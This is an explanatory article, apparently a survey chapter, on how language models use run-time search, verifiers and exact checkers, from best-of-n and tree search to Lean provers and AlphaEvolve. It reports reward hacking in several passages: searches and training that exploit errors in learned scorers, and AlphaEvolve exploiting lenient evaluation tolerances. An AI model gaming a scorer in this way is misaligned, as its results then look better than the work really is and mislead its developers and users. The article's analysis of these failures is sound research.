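Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher true quality. Gao and colleagues also optimised against the same proxies with reinforcement learning, which moved the model much further from its starting point than sampling did for the same improvement. Distance from the starting point is therefore not a valid way to compare how strongly different methods optimise. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in true quality.

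Random errors in the proxy explain only part of this. Selection favours answers that the proxy overrates, just as a planner favours actions that its world model overrates. But if the errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, true quality should still rise, only more slowly than the proxy score. For true quality to fall, the proxy must make a worse kind of error, such as giving a very high score to a rare kind of bad answer. If one answer in 1,000 is of this kind, at least one appears in 1.6% of searches with 16 answers and 63% of searches with 1,000.

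Besides a rise and fall in true quality, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives three other possibilities: quality may keep improving, decline from the start, or decline first and improve later.

### When best-of-n is the best method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much quality best-of-n loses compared with a policy that gives good answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

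C/n + √(n·ε²)

Here C is large if the base model rarely gives the good policy's answers, and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the base model's answers. The first term falls as n grows because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The second term rises with n because a larger sample contains more unusual answers that the reward model may score wrongly.

Even with the best n, the loss from best-of-n can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's loss is proportional to ε. For an error of 0.01, these are about 0.046 and 0.01, again ignoring constants. Best-of-n matches the best method's dependence on ε under a stricter condition, which is that no answer from the good policy is extremely rare in the base model relative to how often the good policy gives it.

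Huang and colleagues also designed a method that achieves the better rate in general. It gives each answer a weight of

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

and draws an answer according to the weights. The user sets β, and the program chooses λ so that the average weight is 1. Suppose three answers score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With β = 0.3, λ comes out at 0.25, and the method returns the top answer 72% of the time, the middle one 28% and the lowest never. A smaller β makes it greedier, and with β = 0.1 it always returns the top answer. Because β limits how strongly the method can favour a high score, drawing more answers does not keep increasing the pressure.

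On grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n first rose and then fell as n grew, while that of the new method levelled off. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall on these problems, but accuracy kept rising with a different correction that also discounts uncertain scores. Both methods reduce the harm from a poor scorer, but neither identifies which high scores are wrong. The amount of training data for the scorer also matters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far to optimise for a given number of human comparisons.

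### Training the model on its best answers

Drawing 16 answers takes about 16 times as much compute as drawing one, but developers can do this sampling during training instead. They draw n answers to each of many questions, keep the best one and train the model to produce it. Meta trained Llama 2 this way in 2023. Other methods train the model to match the whole distribution that best-of-n would produce. In that distribution, with n = 16, the very best answers are almost 16 times as likely as before, an answer at the 90th percentile is 3.3 times as likely, and a median answer is about 2,000 times less likely.

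This is AlphaGo Zero's loop with a simpler search. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that also learn from the results of tree searches.

Wrong answers that the checker accepts end up in the training data. With the 5% checker above, nearly half of the accepted answers to a problem with p = 0.05 would be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that this limits what weaker models can gain when developers filter their answers to train reasoning models. Problems that the model never solves add no correct answers to the training data, however good the checker is.

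### Parallel sampling in products

Several companies sell modes that work on a question in parallel, but have published only brief descriptions of them. In 2025, Google said that Gemini Deep Think generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before it answers. OpenAI said that GPT-5 Pro uses parallel computation at run time, and xAI said that Grok 4 Heavy considers several hypotheses at once.

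In those announcements, the companies did not explain how their systems choose or merge the attempts, or what, if anything, scores them. A system that merges ideas does more than best-of-n, since its final answer can differ from every attempt. The companies also did not report how much of the gain came from parallel attempts and how much from longer reasoning. It is unclear whether the 2026 versions of these modes work the same way.

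In 2025, Anthropic described how it obtained Claude 4's high-compute scores on a benchmark for fixing software bugs. It sampled several attempts, discarded those that broke existing tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. This is best-of-n sampling with an imperfect test followed by a learned scorer. Anthropic presented it as a benchmark procedure, not as the way its products normally answer.

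## Searching over reasoning steps with a learned verifier

Best-of-n sampling scores only finished answers. If a model makes a mistake in the second line of a solution, it still writes out the rest, and the program can reject the solution only at the end. A program that scores partial solutions can drop a bad start early and spend the computation on better ones, but it needs a scorer that can tell good partial solutions from bad ones.

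### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) estimates whether a complete solution is right. Its labels are easy to produce when the training problems have known answers. A program samples many solutions, compares each final answer with the known one, and labels the whole solution right or wrong. Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers for school maths problems in 2021.

A process reward model (PRM) gives a score after every step. Its training labels are harder to get, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which step went wrong. At first, researchers paid people to mark each step, and in 2023 Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset of such labels. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that a PRM trained on this dataset worked badly with Google's PaLM 2 models. Even best-of-n sampling could easily exploit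 its errors. They suspect that the labels didn't transfer because GPT-4 had written the solutions in the dataset.

Snell and colleagues switched to an automatic method known as Math-Shepherd. The model finishes the solution many times from the end of each step, and the share of correct final answers becomes the step's label. If 4 of 16 completions are correct, the label is 0.25. Like AlphaZero's value estimate, the label predicts the result if a particular policy continues from that point, so it depends on the model as well as the step. A valid step gets a low label if the model usually can't finish the solution correctly from there, and a wrong step can get a high one if the model often corrects it later. In their tests, a PRM trained on these labels consistently outperformed an ORM.

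### Beam search on one problem

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each in several ways and discards the weakest. Suppose the problem is to find how much a bakery earns if it bakes 12 trays of 15 rolls and sells two-thirds of the rolls at 40 cents each and the rest at 25 cents each. The program samples four first steps, and a PRM scores them (the scores here are invented).

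| First step | Score |
|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 180 rolls | 0.8 |
| Two-thirds of 12 trays is 8 trays | 0.7 |
| 12 × 15 = 170 rolls | 0.1 |
| 12 + 15 = 27 rolls | 0.1 |

It keeps the best two and samples two continuations of each.

| Start | Next step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 180 rolls | 120 rolls at 40 cents earn $48 | 0.9 |
| 180 rolls | 180 rolls at 40 cents earn $72 | 0.2 |
| 8 trays | 8 × 15 = 120 rolls, which earn $48 | 0.8 |
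| 8 trays | 8 trays at 40 cents earn $3.20 | 0.1 |

The two best partial solutions have both reached $48, and the program samples two endings for each. Three of the four endings add $15 for the other 60 rolls, which gives $63, and their scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The fourth uses the full price for those rolls, which gives $72, and its score is 0.3. Snell and colleagues add up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, so the program chooses $63, with a total of 2.4 against 0.3 for $72.

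Best-of-n with four samples would generate about as much text, but it would finish all four original solutions, including the two that were wrong from the first line. Beam search's weakness is that it can't return to steps it has discarded. If the PRM had scored the two wrong first steps highest, the search could not have recovered the right ones.

### Tree of Thoughts and MCTS over text

Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 framework, can return to earlier branches. Each branch is a "thought", a coherent piece of text such as one line of a calculation. The language model proposes several next thoughts and then rates them using a separate prompt, so the method needs no trained scorer. The program explores the tree with beam search or depth-first search, which follows the top-rated thought as far as it can and backs up when it fails. RAP, from the same year, uses MCTS and has the language model predict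 both the next state and its reward.

MCTS over text selects, expands and scores branches much as AlphaGo Zero does, but its parts are harder to define.

| Part | Chess | Text |
|---|---|---|
| State | The position | The problem and everything written so far |
| Action | A legal move | The next token, line or step |
| Result of an action | A new position, given by the rules | The old text with the new piece added |
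| Value | The expected result of the game | The chance that the final answer will be right |

A search over reasoning steps treats two wordings of the same idea as different states, so it may explore both without detecting the repetition. In chess, by contrast, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so a program can reuse its earlier work.

A chess position has about 30 legal moves, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token continuations. Searching over whole reasoning steps instead of tokens makes the tree smaller, but no rule determines where a step ends, and the program can search only the steps that the model samples.

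The value is hard to estimate because a finished solution can be judged right or wrong only if somebody knows the answer or can check it, whereas the rules of chess give every finished game a result. Even when the answer can be checked, a right answer can follow from bad reasoning.

Wei and colleagues describe several ways around these problems in their survey. LLaMA-Berry, for example, treats each complete solution as a node and each rewrite of it as a branch, so it doesn't have to define what counts as a step. Systems also differ in how they pass scores up the tree. For code with reliable tests, a node can take the highest score found below it, since one working program is enough. Maths systems more often average the scores, so a single mistaken high score does less harm.

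### Search and best-of-n at equal budgets

Snell and colleagues compared the methods on 500 competition maths problems from the MATH benchmark, with budgets of up to 256 generated answers per problem. They also tested look-ahead search, a form of beam search that writes up to k further steps before it scores the current one. To account for these extra steps, they counted k + 1 times as much generation against its budget. They regard look-ahead search as representative of how MCTS would work at run time with a trained PRM.

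Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse than best-of-n. Look-ahead search generally did worst for a given budget.

Results differed greatly between problems, which the averages don't show. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the easiest two levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the third and fourth levels, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n. No method made much progress on the hardest level.

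The decline on easy problems looks like over-optimisation of the PRM. Some searches produced solutions that ended in repetitive, nearly empty steps, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long. A model needs little guidance on problems it usually solves, so a stronger search mostly finds more solutions that the PRM wrongly scores highly. On harder problems, the model rarely finds a correct solution on its own, so guidance can be worth the risk of over-optimisation.

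Snell and colleagues nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the computation (16 answers instead of 64) by choosing the best search settings for each difficulty level. This excludes the computation used to determine how hard a problem is, which took 2,048 samples in their experiment.

Training a model to revise its earlier answers produced a similar saving. Revisions alone worked best on easy problems, and a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts often worked best on hard ones. The revision model also turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones, so the program needed a vote or a verifier to choose among the versions.

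### Search against a larger model

Snell and colleagues also asked whether the same computation would be better used for a larger model. They compared their model with one with about 14 times as many parameters that gave a single answer without search.

A larger model costs more to train and more to run. If it has M times as many parameters and trains on the same data, the smaller model can match its total cost by multiplying its own run-time computation by

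M + 3(M − 1)/R

R is the number of tokens the model generates in use divided by the number it trained on. With M = 14, the smaller model can use about 258 times its usual run-time computation when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79, and 16 times when R is 22. A heavily used model gets less search per question because the computation saved on training is spread over more questions.

The smaller model with search or revisions generally won on easy and medium problems, or when R was low. The larger model generally won on the hardest problems, or under heavy use (high R). The comparison favours the smaller model in some respects, because its method was chosen using each problem's true difficulty, the budget didn't count the PRM's computation, and the larger model used no search.

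*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, a 2025 paper, reports more striking results for newer models. It found that, with the best search settings, a model with 1 billion parameters can beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model can beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on those problems and on AIME, a harder US contest. The best settings again depended on the model, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem. These are maths problems with short, checkable answers, so the results don't show that small models with search match large ones in general.

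*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared run-time strategies on eight models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no strategy was always best.

### How accurate the scorer has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, varied the scorer's accuracy. A language model wrote database queries or short programs for maths problems, and the team simulated a scorer that had access to the right answer but reversed its score a set fraction of the time. The researchers compared tree search with re-ranking (another name for best-of-n) and with repeated correction of a first attempt.

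Tree search did worse than both alternatives when the scorer was right 80% of the time or less. At 90%, its results rose sharply and it began to beat them. Tree search may need such accuracy because errors compound over successive choices. If a search must make five choices in a row and each is right 80% of the time, it stays on the right path only 33% of the time. At 90%, this rises to 59%. Re-ranking makes only one choice, after the solutions are complete.

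Chen and colleagues then tested real scorers on Spider and Bird, two sets of database questions. The scorer is a 13-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate queries, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the right query above the wrong one.

| Scorer | Data | Scorer's accuracy | Re-ranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the query only | Spider | 69.7% | 61.5% | 56.0% |
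| Also sees the result of running it | Spider | 88.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Simulated perfect scorer | Spider | 100% | 71.0% | 76.2% |
| Reads the query only | Bird | 62.1% | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| Also sees the result of running it | Bird | 85.1% | 23.7% | 21.7% |
| Simulated perfect scorer | Bird | 100% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

Letting the scorer see the result of running each query helped far more than changing the search. Tree search beat re-ranking only with the perfect scorer, and the difference was statistically significant only on Spider. With the better of the two real scorers, tree search took 266 seconds per Bird question, compared with 16 for re-ranking, so it would probably have done worse in a comparison at equal computation.

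The 90% threshold comes from one generator and a few tasks, so other systems may need more or less accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo was a better scorer, choosing the right program 93.8% of the time on grade-school maths, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the full search experiments because of its cost.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on both methods

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, with fixed rules that check the final answers to maths and coding problems. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search, and the paper reports why they failed.

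*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises several objections to process reward models (PRMs). General reasoning doesn't divide into clear small steps, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right. A learned scorer also led to reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving the reasoning. Retraining the scorer to prevent this makes the process more complicated and expensive.

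DeepSeek found MCTS difficult because the number of possible token sequences far exceeds the number of continuations in chess. A program can limit the branches at each node, but it may then exclude the right one. The search also needs a value model that can evaluate partial text, which DeepSeek found hard to train. Without a good value model, AlphaZero's loop of search and training does not improve the system.

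DeepSeek did use learned scorers for helpfulness and safety, where no rule can check the answer. It limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

These failures involved using search to improve a model during large-scale training. They don't contradict Snell and colleagues, who used a frozen PRM to choose among solutions at run time.

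### Using tree search to produce training data

rStar-Math, a system by Guan and colleagues from 2025, did get AlphaZero's loop to work for maths. As *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes it, a small language model writes each step as an explanation together with Python code, and the program runs the code to check the step. MCTS explores many such solutions. The resulting solutions train the policy, and the search also supplies data for a better PRM. Guan and colleagues repeated this for four rounds, starting from 747,000 maths problems.

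A model with 7 billion parameters then scored 90.0% on MATH, above OpenAI's o1-preview, and solved 53.3% of AIME problems. The code gave rStar-Math a clear definition of a step and a partial check on each one, which DeepSeek lacked. The check is partial because code can run and still calculate the wrong quantity. The scores reflect both better training and search at run time, and don't show how much each contributed.

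The group's earlier system, rStar, shows that accuracy can depend heavily on how an answer is chosen from the solutions a search finds. In *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024), five small models generated candidate solutions to grade-school maths problems using MCTS with 32 simulations. The weakest model's accuracy was 27.2% when a majority vote chose the answer and 63.9% when a language model checked the reasoning. For the model that did best under voting, the check raised accuracy only from 90.4% to 90.7%. The check also took additional computation.

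Other researchers have tried tree search in training without a PRM. *BFS-PO* (Parascandolo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a group of complete solutions and picks the shortest correct one. It finds the token in that solution where the model was least certain, returns to that point and samples a new group of endings. After three rounds, it trains the model on all the solutions by reinforcement learning.

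Parascandolo and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06 nats, and the choice is nearly automatic. If three tokens have 40%, 35% and 25%, it is 1.08 nats, and another choice might lead to a different argument. A program checks only final answers, so there is no need to define a step or judge partial solutions. They report that the method made models more accurate and their reasoning shorter, including when compared with DAPO, a strong reinforcement learning method that samples its solutions independently. After training, the model answers without the tree.

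Reinforcement learning can also make a later search less useful, because it concentrates probability on solutions that scored well, while search depends on comparing different options. If a model gives one next step 99% of the probability, four samples will all be that step 96% of the time. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) added a term to training that keeps the probabilities more spread out. This improved results slightly, by 1.0–1.3% over the strongest alternatives on three reasoning benchmarks.

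### Searching under a limit on queries

Rating every thought with a language model can take as many queries as generating it. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, avoid this by using the probabilities that the model already computes when it writes. Their method, Levin tree search, always expands the partial solution with the lowest cost:

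cost = number of steps so far / probability of the whole path

Suppose a path has three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The path's probability is their product, 0.36, and dividing the number of steps by it gives 3/0.36, or about 8.3. If the path ends in an answer and belongs to the sampled tree, the search provably reaches some finished answer within 8 expansions, though that answer may be wrong.

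The formula also prevents a common failure of depth-first search. If two first steps have probabilities of 51% and 49%, depth-first search may explore every path below the first before it tries the second. Levin search switches to the second once the paths below the first become too improbable.

Pendurkar and Sharon counted each generated thought as one query and each rating as another. They set the budget high enough for depth-first search to finish every problem.

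| Task | Model | Levin search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.4% | 49.0% |
| Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) | Qwen 2 7B | 21.6% | 12.8% |
| Block stacking, 4 steps | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| Block stacking, 12 steps | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Sorting five numbers | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0% | 47.0% |

Levin search matched or beat depth-first search on every task and model at these budgets, and results were similar when the limit was on time instead of queries. Beam search did well on the easiest block-stacking problems but used up its budget on harder ones. Pendurkar and Sharon didn't compare Levin search with best-of-n or MCTS, so their results show a more efficient way to guide a tree search, but not that tree search is worth using.

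The same gap runs through much of the literature. Wei and colleagues report that MCTS commonly gains 10–40% on tasks with reliable checks, such as maths and programming, but the comparison is with greedy decoding, which writes a single answer. Some of that gain might come just from spending more computation. They recommend that researchers report the cost of each problem as roughly

2 × P_policy × T_policy + 2 × P_eval × T_eval + cost of exact checks

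where P is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens processed, for the model that writes and for the one that scores. If both models have 7 billion parameters and process the same text, scoring doubles the cost. A tree search that generates 64 solutions' worth of text should then face a majority vote over 128 answers, which needs no scorer.

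## Search with an exact checker: proofs and programs

Searches over reasoning steps often fail because a learned scorer ranks a bad solution highest. With a proof checker, a learned value estimate can still guide the search, but its mistakes only waste time because the checker rejects invalid proofs. Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best when the final answer can be checked reliably.

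Most recent systems use Lean, a language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel verifies every step. Lean's main library, mathlib, holds more than 255,000 proofs.

### How AlphaProof builds a proof

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, applies AlphaZero's search and training loop to Lean. In place of a board position it has a proof state, which lists the goals still open and the facts available for each. In place of a move it has a tactic, a command that closes a goal or replaces it with others. The table shows a proof that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. (Lean defines n + 0 as n, but 0 + n = n needs a proof.)

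| Goal | Tactic | Goals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + n = n | Induction on n | 0 + 0 = 0, and 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1 given that 0 + k = k |
| 0 + 0 = 0 | Compute both sides | None |
| 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1 | Regroup the left side | (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1 |
| (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1 | Replace 0 + k with k | None |

Induction creates two goals, and the proof is complete only when both are closed. The search tree therefore branches over the tactics available for each goal, only one of which has to succeed, and over the subgoals a tactic creates, all of which have to be proved. Minimax has the same structure, since a chess player needs only one good move but must have an answer to every reply.

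*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains how AlphaProof scores such a tree. Each tactic subtracts one point, and when a tactic splits a goal, only the longest branch counts. The proof above has four tactics but scores −3, because its longest branch has three. A value network estimates these scores before the proof exists. Suppose it gives the base case −1 and the inductive step −4. Induction then scores −5, with −1 for the induction tactic and −4 for the worse branch, and the program works on the inductive step first. If that step turns out to be impossible, the program has wasted no effort on the base case.

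Otherwise the search resembles AlphaZero's. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes two differences. First, nobody can list every possible tactic, so the network samples some, Lean runs them, and the program discards those that cause errors. The program can return to a state later and sample more. Second, the program runs a single search for each theorem, whereas a chess program must commit to a move and search again after the opponent replies.

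AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal statements. Chen and Jiang note that the translations did not have to be accurate, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. The network first learned to imitate human proofs from mathlib. It then trained on the proofs that its own searches found, and the training program favoured problems that the network solved only some of the time. According to Chen and Jiang, training took tens of thousands of TPU-days (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip).

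### The 2024 Olympiad

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). One of the three was the competition's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

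Contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. People had first translated the problems into Lean by hand.

AlphaProof also had a language model's help in finding the answers it proved. Some of the problems ask for an answer, such as all pairs of numbers with a certain property, and a Lean theorem has to state that answer before it can be proved. According to a passage from the Nature paper on AlphaProof, which a participant quotes in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, and the right one was among them for every problem of this kind.

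### Training on the problem at hand

When AlphaProof could not solve a problem with its ordinary search, it continued to train while working on that problem. A language model wrote many variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and analogues. AlphaProof tried to prove these, learned from its successes, and tried the original again with the improved network. Google DeepMind ran this loop during the contest until AlphaProof found a full solution.

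This method uses run-time compute to improve the policy, whereas a longer tree search would leave the policy unchanged. In Millidge's terms it is amortized optimisation, but over training problems chosen for their closeness to a single target. It doesn't fit well with the usual contrast between learning beforehand and searching at run time.

The Nature paper compares using more computation for tree search with using it to train on variants of a problem. On hard competition problems, increasing the tree search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem raised the share solved by more than 10 percentage points. Training on variants raised it by about another 15 points, but used much more computation. These results show how much a trained network gains from more search, but not what it could prove with no search.

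Kripner and Straka's NanoProof is an open reconstruction of this type of prover and used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. It solved 50.8% of the problems in MiniF2F-Test, a set of competition and undergraduate problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. In one run, the network proposed duplicate tactics at 32% of the nodes, which left the search fewer options to explore. Forcing the tactics' first tokens to vary raised the success rate on a validation set by 2 percentage points when the search was limited to 16 simulations.

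Language models that write whole Lean proofs now score much higher. Seed-Prover, for example, reached 99.6% on MiniF2F. But these provers start from large pretrained models, and Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether search with a small network could compete given equal computation.

### Evolving programs

Some problems require a construction rather than a proof, and a program can score each construction. FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, search for programs that produce such constructions. They keep a population of programs, put some of the best into a prompt, and ask a language model for an improved version. An evaluator runs and scores each new program, and those that score well are added to the population.

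FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three on a line, where lines wrap around at the edges. The aim is to find as large a cap set as possible. The user supplies a fixed program that goes through every possible point in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities.

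In four dimensions there are 81 points, and the population might contain these two functions:

| Function | Priority | Points kept |
|---|---|---|
| First | The same for every point, so the program takes them in numerical order | 16 |
| Second | Higher for points (x, y, z, w) where z equals x² + y², counting in remainders after division by 3 | 18 |

The prompt contains both functions in order of score and a request for the next version. Suppose the model writes three versions. One crashes, so FunSearch discards it. Another keeps 16 points, and the third keeps 20, the most possible in four dimensions. Both working versions join the population, but the one that keeps 20 is more likely to appear in later prompts because its score is higher. FunSearch runs several populations side by side and periodically replaces the weakest with copies of good programs from the others, so that one early success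 doesn't take over the search.

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points; the previous record was 496. The result is easy to check because any two points determine the third on their line, so a program has to test only 130,816 pairs. It does not establish how large a cap set can be.

AlphaEvolve can change whole programs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how it uses Gemini to write Python programs that can be hundreds of lines long. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. Anyone can verify the new method by multiplying out its formulas. AlphaEvolve also arranged 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. On a collection of more than 50 mathematical problems,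 it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

DeepMind also tested AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and the sphere problem with parts removed one at a time, and each removal made the results worse. The most informative version had no evolution and gave the language model the same starting program every time, which is close to best-of-n sampling. Its weaker results suggest that AlphaEvolve gains from building on programs it had already found, as well as from making many attempts.

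Later systems reduced the number of attempts or trained the model during the search. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released in 2025, needed only about 150 candidate programs to find a record arrangement of 26 circles in a square. ThetaEvolve (2025) and TTT-Discover (2026) use the evaluator's scores to update the language model while it works on a single problem. As with AlphaProof's variants, their search produces a specialised policy as well as a solution. TTT-Discover's training objective favours the best result over the average one, because a discovery needs only one success. The system improved on AlphaEvolve's bound for an Erdős problem about how much two sets of numbers must overlap.

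### What an exact checker misses

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but the statement may not mean what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A translator who writes (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers has written a false statement. If the translator accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

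In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. It shows that solutions can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid, so it leaves open the case without a force. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the proof led to a dispute of this sort, over whether the formal statement faithfully expresses the informal one.

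The software around the kernel can fail too. Kripner and Straka found that Lean REPL, a common interface for automated provers, accepted some invalid proofs, so they exported every proof NanoProof found and checked it again as a separate file. Lean also lets a file with an unfinished proof compile if the gap is marked "sorry". *IneqAgent* (2026), a prover for inequalities, allows "sorry" in partial proofs but rejects any final proof that contains it.

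Programs usually have to pass only a set of tests, and faulty solutions can pass them too, as Stroebl and colleagues found. A developer can instead specify in Lean what a program must do and search for a proof that it does so on every input. This can take a lot of compute. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) measured an average of 139,000 tokens per specification with GPT-5.4 in one set of experiments on large-number arithmetic. The proof also guarantees only what the specification requires. If the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

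Evolutionary search is especially good at finding flaws in a scoring function. Suppose the evaluator requires points to be at least 1 apart but accepts 0.999999 to allow for rounding. A search for the smallest arrangement can shrink any valid one by a millionth and count the result as an improvement. When the mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025, it often exploited lenient scoring of this kind. Exact arithmetic fixes this particular flaw, but the user has to notice it first.

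### Reasoning models that use Lean

By 2026, many provers combined a general reasoning model with Lean. The model can write a whole proof or a plan in ordinary language, so the search can take larger steps than single tactics. *Aristotle* (2025), from the company Harmonic, still runs a tree search over tactics, but its network can also read an informal proof of the theorem. A separate reasoning process can break a large task into lemmas and pass them to the search.

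*VERITAS* (2026) reuses the valid steps of failed proofs. Suppose a model writes a ten-step proof and Lean reports an error at the seventh step. The program first tries to replace that step with a fixed set of automatic tactics. If this doesn't complete the proof, it keeps the first six steps, once Lean has confirmed them, as a new state from which the model can continue. Lean thus checks partial work exactly, whereas the process reward models of the previous section could only estimate its correctness. However, Lean confirms only that the steps are valid, so a learned critic still has to judge whether they lead toward a complete proof. *IneqAgent* similarly uses a language model's score to help decide which partial proof to extend, while only Lean determines whether the final proof is correct.

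*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) gives the model much less information. It searches over proof plans in ordinary language and uses Lean's verdict only as a reward for the tree search, so the model never sees an error message. The paper also argues for auditing the resulting proofs at the kernel level.

These combinations work well on competition problems. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a US university competition, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. The same tools can also formalise research. Gauss, from the company Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the prize-winning sphere-packing proofs in 8 and 24 dimensions. For dimension 8, it built on a plan prepared by people.

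Some systems find the proof in ordinary language first and formalise it afterwards. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved the main case of a problem of Erdős and Graham by writing, checking and revising its own arguments in ordinary language. *LeanMarathon* (2026) then formalised the resulting paper and a second paper on Erdős problems. It proved seven main theorems and needed 258 lemmas and theorems in total. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

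Several research agents use language models to check informal proofs without formalising them. Liu describes one, Rethlas, which alternates between a generator and a verifier. On a problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu helped develop some of these agents and chose the examples, so the examples don't show how often the loop helps. Because the verifier is a language model, repeated attempts can still produce a wrong proof that it accepts.

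### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. They fall into 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The exceptions include results on the Riemann zeta function and on a case of the Hodge conjecture.

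A single agent responding to a single prompt produced nearly all the results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American. This suggests most of the search happened in the model's own reasoning, without a large tree or population of programs around it. Outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the model's name, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI did release summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results.

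OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant. One problem can lead to several manuscripts, so these figures don't give a success rate.

About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation shortly after the release, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Finding errors in the others depends on readers and on tools less reliable than Lean. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Liu reports that OSVerify, an agent in which one language model proposes errors and another tests them, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Some of these mistakes may be easy to repair, and Liu presents and promotes the tool, so this is weaker evidence than a review by independent specialists.

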